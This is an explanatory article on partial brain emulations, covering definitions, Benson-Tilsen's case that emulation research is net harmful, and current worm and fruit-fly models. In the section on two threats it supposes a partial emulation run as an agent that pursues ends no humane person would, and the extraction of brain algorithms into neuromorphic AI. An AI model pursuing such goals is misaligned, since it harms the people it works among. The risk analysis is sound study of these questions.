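# Partial Brain Emulation and the Risk of Capable, Non-Human Agents Before Uploads

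## What is a partial brain emulation?

Whole brain emulation (WBE), often called uploading, means making a computer program that thinks and acts as a particular person does. Researchers would scan that person's brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it. Nobody can do this yet. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that human emulation was a few decades away and that emulations of fruit flies and larval zebrafish would likely come much sooner.

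Brain emulation interests people who study the risks of artificial intelligence because a faithful copy of a decent person should also be decent, whereas no one can promise that a machine mind built from scratch will be. But research aimed at a complete copy may first produce partial ones, which might keep much of the person's intelligence while lacking much of what makes that person humane and predictable. How serious this risk is depends partly on what counts as a partial emulation, and writers on the subject use the term in more than one sense.

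### Emulation, scanning and functionalization

The standard definitions come from two Oxford researchers, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, who took the word "emulation" from computer science. A simulation reproduces what a system does. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of what it does. They put this formally. Suppose a system has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that takes in the input I, and suppose it produces an output O by a rule g:

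x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with its own rule F, simulates the original if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

A strict standard would require an emulation to do exactly what the original brain would have done. No emulation would meet it, because even the smallest differences in starting point grow in chaotic systems, and as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard does something the original might well have done.

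They also claim that emulating a brain requires a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not an understanding of the brain as a whole. They concede that in practice some understanding is necessary, if only to know which data to collect. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, turns these two requirements into two tasks, scanning and functionalization. Its author worked with the AI model Opus 4.6 and relied mostly on other people's surveys for the science, so the memo is more useful for its vocabulary than as independent evidence.

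Scanning means recording which neurons in a particular brain connect to which, through what synapses, and how strongly. The resulting map of connections is called a connectome. Current scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section.

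Functionalization means working out the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience. In artificial neural network terms, the scan supplies the trained weights, and functionalization supplies the program that runs them and keeps training them. An emulation needs both. Even a perfect wiring diagram would not reveal the rules, because electron microscopy shows a synapse's shape but very little of its chemistry, which does much to determine how the synapse behaves. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the whole field, therefore treats recording the activity of living brains as a capability that emulation needs alongside mapping dead ones.

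### From milliseconds to weeks

The rules are hard to pin down partly because a brain changes at several speeds at once.

The fastest changes are electrical. Signals arriving at a neuron's synapses push the voltage across its membrane up or down. If the voltage crosses a threshold, ion channels open and a spike runs down the axon, triggering the release of neurotransmitter onto the next cells. This takes milliseconds, and the equations for it have held up in experiments for decades. It is still unclear how much detail to keep. A model that divides each neuron into compartments to capture activity in its branches needs about a hundred times the computing power of one that treats the neuron as a single point.

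Synapses adjust to recent use over hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds. A synapse that has just fired several times may briefly pass signals on more strongly, or more weakly as its store of transmitter runs down, and then it recovers. Neuroscientists call this short-term plasticity. In long-term plasticity, particular patterns of activity strengthen or weaken a synapse over minutes to hours, and the change persists. Most neuroscientists think a large part of memory depends on it. Over days to weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones, so even the wiring diagram goes out of date.

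The slower the process, the more molecular machinery it involves, such as enzyme cascades, gene activation and protein synthesis, and the less researchers know about it. Calling a brain model "accurate" therefore means little without saying for how long. A model that reproduced the brain's electrical behaviour but left out all lasting plasticity would be a frozen emulation. It might respond much as the original person would for some seconds or minutes, but it could not learn anything or form new memories.

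### Two senses of "partial"

Sandberg and Bostrom already used the phrase "partial brain emulations" in 2008, in passing, for emulations of subsystems or small volumes of a brain. They left these off their ladder of success criteria, which climbs from a parts list and a complete scan, through a database of the brain, to three grades of working emulation. A functional emulation shows basic brain activity, such as the patterns of sleep and waking. A species-generic emulation has the full range of typical human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn. An individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. (Further rungs, about social roles, consciousness and personal identity, they list but set aside.)

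The term matters much more in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay in which the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that work towards emulation will speed up dangerous AI. For him, a whole brain emulation must behave "truly as a human" even over long timescales. A partial emulation is anything that embodies some of what makes the human brain powerful, even if it cannot speak, think or learn. His example is a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. He also uses the term for the methods and knowledge that would let someone build such things.

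That definition is very broad. In a narrower sense, closer to what most people will picture, a partial brain emulation is a running agent, a program that emulates enough of a brain to perceive, pursue goals and act, but not enough to be a person. If a model of one neuron counts, partial emulations will obviously come before whole ones, but that doesn't tell us when a capable, non-human agent will appear, or whether one will. This is harder to establish, and an argument that goes from neuron models to a conclusion about agents hasn't established it.

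Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the brain's innate drives, raised a related complaint in the discussion under the essay. He would rather ask what something is, what it enables and what people could learn from it than argue over whether it is a partial emulation. Those are surely better questions for judging a particular project, but a general term is still useful. The most useful definition falls between the broad sense and the narrow one. It defines a partial brain emulation as a model that reproduces some, but not all, of the parts or processes that make a brain intelligent. Such a model can lack whole regions, or it can have every neuron in place but lack, say, long-term plasticity.

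### Four kinds of system, in order of likeness

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes to AI at or above the human level. On the de novo route, programmers devise algorithms that produce intelligence without copying a brain. Today's large language models belong here, even though they are called neural networks. On the neuromorphic route, designers use some key features of the human brain's architecture without copying a particular person. (Chip designers use "neuromorphic" for hardware that imitates neurons, which is a separate subject.) The third route is whole brain emulation, which copies a particular person.

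Eth also mentions a simulation of a generic human brain and places it between neuromorphic AI and the emulation of a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder also puts species-generic emulation one rung below individual emulation. A generic emulation would not be partial in the sense above, because it would have every part and process of a human brain, although it would not reproduce any particular person.

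Partial emulations fall between neuromorphic AI and complete emulations, but they can't be neatly ranked within that range. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven scales, among them the accuracy of the connections, the share of neurons included, plasticity, and the modelling of neuromodulators, the chemicals that tune whole circuits at once. One model might have a perfect connectome but no plasticity, while another has random wiring but faithful rules for learning. There is no good way to say which is more like a brain, so any graph with "brain-likeness" along the bottom assumes a ranking that doesn't exist.

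### Three awkward cases

One researcher told MIT's McGovern Institute that scientists have no consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would be.

A frozen emulation of a named person can include every neuron and still be partial, because it lacks some of the brain's processes. It can meet the definition used by Zanichelli and colleagues, who call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. On Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, the rung for individual emulations roughly requires that the emulation resemble that person more than anyone else. A frozen emulation might do so for a minute or so, yet it fails the rung below, which requires a full capacity to learn. A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's essay calls such emulations "t-humans", meaning snapshots that behave like a human for t seconds. Benson-Tilsen would not count one as a whole brain emulation, and he seems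 right, because most of what people hope for or fear from an upload, such as mastering a new field or changing its mind about something important, takes longer than a minute and requires learning.

A model of the human cortex without a hypothalamus is partial by any definition, and it shows that neuron counts can be a poor guide to completeness. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. The steering subsystem holds the core logic of the innate drives, spread over a few thousand idiosyncratic groups of neurons with jobs such as tracking loneliness. It is so small that a model of everything else in the brain would easily clear the 90% threshold. A commenter on *Straightforward steps to marginally improve odds*, a forum post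 in favour of emulation research, objected that such a "quasi-cortex" would lose the usual reason for trusting uploads, which is that they contain whatever produces care and wisdom in people. Whether that objection holds depends on how far human values come from the steering subsystem, which is an empirical question.

Language models trained on human text are not partial emulations by the definition above, because their makers copied the outputs of brains but none of the mechanisms. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a similar example, a model trained on one person's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far less information than it would take to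 specify the writer's brain. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour without the brain's architecture. Byrnes uses the word "emulation" more loosely and calls them a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know.

The distinction between emulation and simulation becomes less clear when researchers train a model on something closer to the brain. If they cannot measure a component, they can set its parameters by training the model until it matches recordings, behaviour or performance on a task. This gap-filling produces a model that emulates the measured components and simulates the others.

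### Two different threats

People who call partial emulations dangerous may have either of two things in mind.

One threat is that the partial emulation itself turns out to be a dangerous agent. Someone runs it, connects it to the world and gives it work, and it pursues ends that no humane person would. This threat applies only to partial emulations in the narrow sense. The model must be able to act, pursue a goal for long enough to matter, and do so well enough to cause damage, which rules out a model of an isolated neuron.

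The other is extraction, in which other people study the emulation, or the tools that produced it, work out what makes brains so good at learning, and build a powerful system of their own on that principle. The emulation itself need never run as an agent. The result is neuromorphic AI, and any care the emulation's makers took over its character does not carry over to the new system. Benson-Tilsen's essay is mainly about extraction. When a commenter proposed starting safely with animals, he replied that while the project worked its way up to a human brain, someone else could take the emulated mouse, multiply its cortex and train the result by machine learning.

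The two threats depend on different facts and call for different precautions. The agent threat depends on what goals the model would have and how it would behave, and running it on a secure computer with few connections offers some protection. The extraction threat depends instead on how much an outsider could learn from the project and how useful that knowledge would be. The relevant precaution against extraction is secrecy, which does not make a badly made agent safer for the people running it.

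### The "uncanny valley"

The phrase "uncanny valley" is sometimes used in discussions of partial brain emulation, but it comes from robotics. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori conjectured that people warm to robots as they look more human, but that this liking drops sharply into revulsion when the robots are nearly lifelike and recovers only as the likeness becomes complete. He placed corpses and realistic artificial hands at the bottom of the dip.

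When Mori's uncanny valley curve is applied to emulations, its height represents safety instead of how people feel about the system. The valley is the supposed range of brain-likeness in which a system is capable but less safe than either a plainly artificial one or a complete emulation. Unlike Mori's robots, which are unpleasant to look at but otherwise harmless, a mind in this valley might be pleasant to interact with despite being less safe.

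"Uncanny valley" is not an established term for this risk. The nearest use comes from a workshop summarised in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. The neuroscientist Randal Koene asked whether emulation might itself be the runaway scenario that people fear from AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, answered that there might be an uncanny valley of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human. A forum commenter, whose formal training in neuroscience was one introductory course, separately wondered whether anyone had spoken of a "mental uncanny valley" before, but was discussing whether a flawed upload would still pass for the same person. The commenter also doubted that there would be many borderline cases, expecting small errors either to compound within minutes or to be damped out by the brain's own feedback. Writers who have graphed such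 a dip use other names for it. Eth, who plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain, calls his graph a J-curve, and Benson-Tilsen, who considers the value of emulation research as it progresses, uses the term "knee curve".

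## Why would partial emulations come before complete ones?

Around 2011, people who mostly wanted emulation to succeed began to worry that work toward a complete emulation would produce something worse first. Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011) reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full breadth of human abilities. Salamon agreed, partly because psychologists already know a lot about people, so a project could choose whom to emulate and design institutions for the emulations in advance.

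After the 2011 Summit, the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a two-day strategy workshop. Accounts of the Summit workshops from those years describe complete agreement that uploads should ideally come before AGI. But the 2011 group's tentative best guess was that humanity should not speed up the technology needed for uploads.

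One of the people involved explained the apparent contradiction in an online comment. High-fidelity uploads would be welcome, the commenter wrote, but uploading is difficult, and some of the easier discoveries it depends on would let people build brain-inspired AI that has neither a human upbringing nor faithfully copied human emotions. The commenter saw no way to get uploads without getting that AI first.

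Participants at the 2011 workshop, however, gave most weight to timing. They thought work on emulation would, if anything, make machine superintelligence arrive sooner, and that this would make a good outcome less likely. The group's advice could therefore stand even if partial emulations never appeared. A critic pointed out that the same reasoning counted against speeding up de novo AI, and the institute's side agreed.

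Salamon set out the technical reason for the worry in a talk prepared with her colleague Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. Emulation has three main inputs: computer hardware, brain imaging, and the computational neuroscience needed to interpret the images. Hardware is hard to influence, but engineers can automate imaging and funders can pay for more neuroscience, which she thought was the most likely bottleneck. However, all three inputs also speed up brain-like AI, so whether extra funding helps depends on which technology it speeds up more, and by how much. Salamon didn't claim to know, and called this the part of the plan she was least certain about.

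According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described emulation as coupled with neuromorphic AI. People who try to build emulations may therefore get neuromorphic AI, which he considered the least safe of the three routes that Eth compares. He also observed that an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to do economically useful work. If he is right, a project that gradually improves its emulations will produce useful ones before it produces any with human values.

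Others were less worried. Opinion at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Bostrom worked, leaned weakly in favour of emulation, while opinion at the Singularity Institute leaned weakly against it. A researcher at the Oxford institute reported that the colleagues who knew most about neurobiology thought it hardest to get neuromorphic AI out of a partial emulation, and those who knew least thought it easiest. This is hearsay about a small group, but it is a reason to be cautious about arguments on this subject from people outside neuroscience, who have made most of them.

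### Benson-Tilsen's premises

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave the argument its fullest form in 2026. He describes himself as nowhere near an expert in neuroscience and his opinions as mostly recent. His case rests on five premises:

1. A whole brain emulation needs many different components, and researchers can get any of them partly right without getting it completely right.
2. The components differ greatly in difficulty. Some brain regions, cell types and processes are much harder than others to measure, understand or compute.
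3. Progress on them is incremental. Expensive, noisy, partial results come first, and cheaper and more complete ones follow.
4. Some incomplete sets of components already carry capability, because they include enough of what makes human brains powerful.
5. AI developers will take whatever is useful, copy it and train it.

If all five hold, any project that could eventually produce a true emulation will first put dangerous capabilities within other people's reach. Benson-Tilsen is much more confident of this than of any claim about which kind of research would create the danger. For instance, he doesn't know whether mapping connectomes would by itself help AI developers. Steven Byrnes is enthusiastic about some connectome projects and disagrees with him about those, but accepts the conclusion for projects that aim at a true human emulation.

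Benson-Tilsen counts even a model of one neuron as a partial emulation, so partial emulations could come first without creating the danger. The danger arises only if the components that make a brain capable become available well before the ones that make it humane, or before anyone can assemble a complete emulation.

### Between 5% and 95%

Benson-Tilsen thinks that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. Nobody has a list of the problems to calculate a percentage from, so the range is best read as "more than a little and less than nearly everything".

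His "knee curve" graphs the same idea. As research progresses, its value to humanity falls below zero because other people can use the pieces. The value stays negative until the project fully succeeds, then rises sharply. He expects a project that makes progress to stop somewhere in the middle, since getting some of the brain's capabilities into a computer is much easier than getting all of them. He therefore expects emulation research to do harm by default.

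A simple inequality shows what this depends on. Let p be the probability that a project which makes serious progress goes on to finish, B the benefit of a complete emulation, and H the harm that the project's partial results add. A project that finishes has passed through the middle stage too, so it does the harm H either way. It is worth starting only if

pB > H

Benson-Tilsen believes that p is small and H is large, but he allows for exceptions that are consistent with the inequality. If emulation turned out to be fairly easy, with few intermediate stages, p would be higher and H lower. If another group had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a powerful AI, an emulation project could add little further harm, and he thinks it might be worth racing to finish.

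Some supporters of emulation think the benefit is worth hurrying for. The Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, which Anders Sandberg co-hosted, discussed speeding up emulation or brain-computer interfaces so that software minds derived from humans would exist in time to reduce the risk from unaligned AGI. Development would have to speed up a great deal. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds essentially no overlap between expert forecasts for human emulation, which start in the mid-2040s, and forecasts for AGI. If a rushed project still finished too late to reduce that risk, B would be much smaller, and the project's partial results would already have done much of their harm.

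One weakness of the knee curve is that it treats all progress as alike. One project might have perfected brain scanning but have no idea how neurons learn, while another has worked out how the cortex learns but cannot scan anything larger than a grain of sand. Both might be about halfway to a complete emulation, but the second would be far more useful to an AI developer. Research can do a lot of harm when it is 20% of the way there, or rather little at 60%, depending on which problems people solve first.

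### Uneven difficulty

The premise about difficulty has the best evidence, most obviously the differences in brain size. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulations of some organisms with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, in a brain 10,000 times as large. A human has about a million times as many neurons as the fly, in a brain 30 million times as large. For both mice and humans, modellers will probably have to extrapolate from partial data because of physical limits on recording from the whole brain.

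Slow processes are harder to emulate than fast ones. Changes in the shape of a neuron's membrane, or in which genes are active, can alter over hours how the cell responds within milliseconds, and Benson-Tilsen asks how anyone would build a model neuron that includes these effects. He suggests judging the difficulty of emulation by past attempts to model a single living cell in enough detail to predict its behaviour in many environments and over many timescales. That comparison suggests emulation is harder than copying a program from a hard drive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that expert forecasts generally give dates for simulating a human brain for a few seconds, which is much easier than simulating one for a useful working life.

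Brain regions also differ in how easily researchers can understand them. If Byrnes is right that the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, then understanding a small piece of it means understanding much of the rest. Thousands of studies have examined circuit patterns that recur throughout the cortex, and atlases already record gene expression in every kind of cell in the mouse cortex. The steering subsystem has a few thousand idiosyncratic groups of neurons, which researchers have to study separately. Byrnes estimates that they carefully characterise about ten more of these groups each year, so finishing at that rate would take centuries.

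The argument for danger depends on this order, in which the general machinery of intelligence comes early and the innate drives come late. But lasting plasticity is one of the slow processes, which are hard to emulate, and a model without it would lack much of what makes a brain powerful. Benson-Tilsen himself guesses that an emulation accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. Because some components are harder to emulate than others, incomplete models will almost certainly come first. But this uneven difficulty is much weaker evidence that dangerous models will come long before complete ones, because some of the components that would make them dangerous are also hard to emulate.

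### A late jump

Having many problems to solve does not guarantee smooth progress. A project to build a brain scanner could, for example, have no scan data for the first 95% of its work and then get everything at once. Benson-Tilsen considers this possible but very unlikely, because scanning methods have improved in several ways at once, including cost, resolution, speed and depth, and will probably continue to do so.

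The way the field is organised supports the view that partial emulations would come first. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists recording brain activity, reconstructing the wiring and building the digital model as three separate capabilities. It counts only a few hundred researchers working on emulation worldwide, scattered across academic labs. Researchers who work separately on parts of a problem tend to publish partial results.

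A late jump from poor emulations to good ones is more plausible than the scanner example suggests. Once a method works reliably on a large block of tissue, scanning the rest of a brain is mostly repetition. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows months for preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain, and more months for testing on mice and collecting data on how neurons behave. If several human scans were already in storage when someone worked out the last important rule of plasticity, the step from a poor emulation to a good one could be very short. Supporters of emulation also hope to model one neuron, or one small column of cortex, in great detail and then reuse the model across the brain, which would also make the final stage quick. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an older forum thread, allows that high-fidelity emulations might work before any low-fidelity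 one does.

Even if complete emulations arrived suddenly, the knowledge behind them could have built up gradually. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists what researchers need to learn from small organisms before they move on to mammals, including which structures are essential and how much models improve with more data. Researchers would have these answers years before a human upload. A detailed, reusable model of a cortical column would be even more worrying, because AI developers would want a component that works anywhere in the cortex.

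Around the time of the Summit workshops, one forum participant proposed deliberately causing a late jump. If imaging improved fast enough, good scans would be ready when modelling caught up, and people would have little reason to run a crude emulation. Another participant replied that brain-inspired AI would probably need less hardware and that a project insisting on high fidelity would be at a disadvantage in any race. This participant saw no likely path to complete emulations first unless developers were willing to hold back on a huge scale. A late jump could shorten the period in which only partial emulations exist, which would reduce the risk that someone runs one as an agent. It would do less to prevent extraction, because useful discoveries could still leak out over the preceding years.

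### Copying without understanding

A different objection is that researchers might copy a brain without learning how it works, leaving AI developers nothing to extract. Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that emulation requires only the low-level parts and local rules seems to support this. Benson-Tilsen grants that the idea is coherent, since someone with a scanner that recorded every atom could, in principle, simulate all the atoms without forming a theory of the brain.

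Byrnes considers this totally impractical. He says that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating the individual transistors, so a usable emulation requires understanding the logic at a higher level. The comparison is a good argument against copying a brain atom by atom, but it doesn't rule out intermediate levels of detail. A model that treats each neuron as a set of electrical compartments is far above the level of atoms and still requires no theory of thought. According to *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, Henry Markram, who directed Europe's Human Brain Project, asserted that modellers could reproduce neurons' firing patterns without anything like the full complexity of gene expression and protein formation.

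Benson-Tilsen also agrees that an emulation need not include every protein and lipid, which makes the task somewhat easier than it would otherwise be. But he argues that people who call emulation feasible usually have some method in mind for saving effort, and that each such method moves away from pure copying. They would fit missing parameters by machine learning, test draft rules on small circuits, or replace molecular detail with a summary of its effects. All of these methods require building partial models and learning from them.

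He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on understanding the brain. A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and could probably do so much earlier. Someone else could train that piece without knowing how it works, much as engineers train artificial neural networks without being able to explain what each connection does. Copying without understanding might leave the brain's principles undiscovered, but people would still have the tools and know that they work.

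### Would AI developers take the pieces?

*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* describes how knowledge could pass from brain emulation to AI. Some teams will try to reproduce brain tissue accurately, while others will want only a useful method of computing. The second group will learn all it can from the first, and some people will work in both over their careers. When the emulation teams discover how a circuit works, AI builders can apply the principle to simplified neurons and drop most of the biological detail, which saves a great deal of computing power.

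Governments and companies already encourage this exchange. In November 2024 the US National Institutes of Health held a two-day workshop on how data, tools and technologies from its BRAIN Initiative could advance work where neuroscience and AI meet (NIH, 2024). Benson-Tilsen points to a company called Flourish, which he understands to have $500 million in funding. One of its neuroscientists has said it wants to collect data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". If an emulation project published its results in the ordinary way, such organisations could use them without stealing anything.

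It is less clear what they would gain. A reader of the 2011 workshop's report accepted that model neurons would come before whole emulations but doubted that brain-like AI would, because the step from neurons to intelligence might be about as hard as the step from transistors to intelligence. Another reader replied that evolution has already optimised neurons for building intelligence, whereas nobody has done this for transistors, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. That is a fair reply, but the example may be hard to use without a detailed scan. The forum participant who wanted faster imaging suspected that builders of brain-inspired AI would need either such a scan or an impractical amount of trial and error. Assuming high-fidelity emulation was feasible, this participant put the chance that neuromorphic AI was also feasible at about 0.5.

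There is little evidence so far for the premise about appropriation. Neuroscientists who want closer ties with AI researchers describe the two fields as only loosely connected, and Benson-Tilsen has the impression that few ideas have passed from brain research into AI. He thinks this is because emulation research has not progressed far enough to offer much worth taking. He may be right, but the evidence would look the same if AI developers had little use for brain data at any stage.

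MICrONS, a public dataset on the wiring and activity of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, is a better test. Byrnes thinks a whole-brain connectome would add little to what smaller studies have already revealed about how the cortex learns. Benson-Tilsen concedes that MICrONS, if it is already of high quality, is some kind of argument that further mapping would add little danger. He adds that human cortex may differ enough from mouse cortex that mapping it could give AI developers new ideas, or let them build new emulations that are poor copies but become capable after training.

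## How much of a brain can be emulated today?

No one has emulated the whole brain of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. The best models reproduce a few behaviours of worms and fruit flies. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models on ten dimensions of realism. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features they looked for were missing from every model.

They keep Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulating a brain and emulating it, and add a minimum standard that a model must meet to count as an emulation. A model can meet this standard and still be inaccurate, so they judge accuracy separately, by comparing the model's predictions with the living animal. Max Schons, in his essay for Asimov Press, says any viable emulation must include a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, plasticity, and some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as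 hormones. No existing model has all of these.

Mapping and recording have gone further than modelling, but they also fall off steeply as brains get bigger. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found the following:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, in about ten datasets | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80%, roughly once a second |
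| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Single cells in part of the brain, the rest only coarsely |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, all in the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

### The worm

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. It took 15 years to make because the available computers were too weak and the team had to trace neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. A modern home computer can easily run a model of the worm's whole nervous system, so the worm is a good test of whether a wiring diagram is enough to emulate a brain.

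The wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans has not so far been enough to emulate its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe experiments in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that one would not predict from the wiring diagram, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

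The most complete worm model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. They took the cell shapes and the body from OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011. In OpenWorm, signals run only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm adds feedback from the body to the neurons, so the worm's movements change what it senses.

Zhao and colleagues modelled 136 of the neurons in fine detail, dividing each into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and including 14 types of ion channel. They checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. The connectome shows which neurons connect but not how each synapse behaves, so they used an optimisation procedure to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. They did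 not strictly require each synapse to match the real neuron's neurotransmitter. They then connected the network to a simulated soft body with 96 muscles, in a simplified model of water.

The resulting worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant much as a real one does. To test the activity inside it, the team measured how closely pairs of neurons rise and fall together, in the model and in real worms. The mean squared error between the two sets of correlations was 0.076, so the typical error was about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, a fair but not close match. This is also weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the team had tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity. Damaging the model gave a more persuasive result, showing that the wiring contributes to the movement. When the team removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, activity across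 the network broke down and the worm moved forward less well.

BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and every behaviour except this one. Real worms also sleep, search systematically when food disappears, and learn to approach smells they associate with food. No worm model includes neuropeptides, slow chemical signals of which the worm has over 300 kinds.

Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* proposes a stricter test. A simulated worm should react as a real one would when poked or exposed to light, and it should keep behaving like a worm even as errors accumulate. No model is close to passing. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposes the worm as the test bed for "a first actual attempt" at modelling a brain from its molecules and wiring upwards.

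### The fruit fly

In October 2024, a consortium called FlyWire published the complete wiring of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the fly connectome into a running model by treating every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. In its standard form, such a unit obeys one equation:

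τ dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + I(t)

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane. Without input, it decays to its resting value, V_rest, at a rate set by τ. I(t) is the input from other neurons. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V resets.

The input term is based on the fly's anatomy. When a neuron fires, it changes the input to each neuron it connects to, and the change is larger if the two share more synapses. Whether it excites or inhibits them depends on its neurotransmitter, which software can infer from the electron microscope images. The researchers run experiments by switching on some sensory neurons in the model to see which other neurons become active.

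They tested the model on feeding and grooming. When they activated the model's sugar- or water-tasting neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to those tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They then activated neurons in the model's feeding region group by group to find those that would make motor neurons fire, and confirmed the predictions by stimulating the same neurons in living flies with light. The model also accurately predicted how tastes interact, such as when an attractive taste competes with an aversive one. Activating touch-sensitive neurons in the model activated a small set of cells that matched the known circuit for grooming the antennae.

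These are good results for a model built from wiring and neurotransmitter identity and not fitted to recordings of the whole brain. But the successes mostly concern which neurons become active, and whether a motor neuron fires, along fairly direct routes from sense organs to muscles. Schons says only that the activity matched recordings from real flies "to a reasonable degree", and adds that most of the virtual brain was silent so that it would not interfere with the feeding response. Wiring may predict much less about behaviour that depends on hunger, mood or memory, none of which the model represents.

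### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

In March 2026, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released videos of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, stopping to groom itself and eating banana. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), the company also claimed it wanted to emulate a full mouse brain within two years.

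Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published a few days later, is far more cautious. The team joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, another group's simulated fly body with 87 joints. (Philip Shiu worked on the project and also co-authored Zanichelli and colleagues' survey.) Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. If virtual dust lands on the antennae, the program activates the touch neurons there, and the brain model calculates the resulting neural activity. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body and number over 1,000 in a real fly. In the demonstration, two of the neurons it reads control steering, another sets the forward speed, and a few more trigger grooming and feeding.

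The brain model sends commands like "go forward" or "turn left" to software controllers, which move the legs. These controllers can already walk because they were trained to imitate real flies. In a living fly, the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, controls the legs, but the demonstration leaves it out. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written in response, points out that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and told the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* goes further and argues that even random signals could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a body.

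Eon Systems concedes much of this. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and it describes the activity of the fly's visual system as "somewhat decorative" because that activity has little effect on what the fly does.

Independent scientists who spoke to The Verge were unimpressed. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, wanted clearly defined measures and a comparison with real data. Andregg had claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but Bates noted that the company's account did not explain the figure. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal said the company had still given too little detail to validate its claims. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the group was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain, because it lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. This criticism is slightly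 unfair because the model includes both, although it infers them from anatomy instead of measuring them.

Andregg stood by his claim and replied that uploading comes in levels. But by that standard, Shiu and colleagues' model was already a partial upload before Eon Systems gave it a body. The model is a partial brain emulation, and attaching a body with ready-made skills doesn't make it any more complete.

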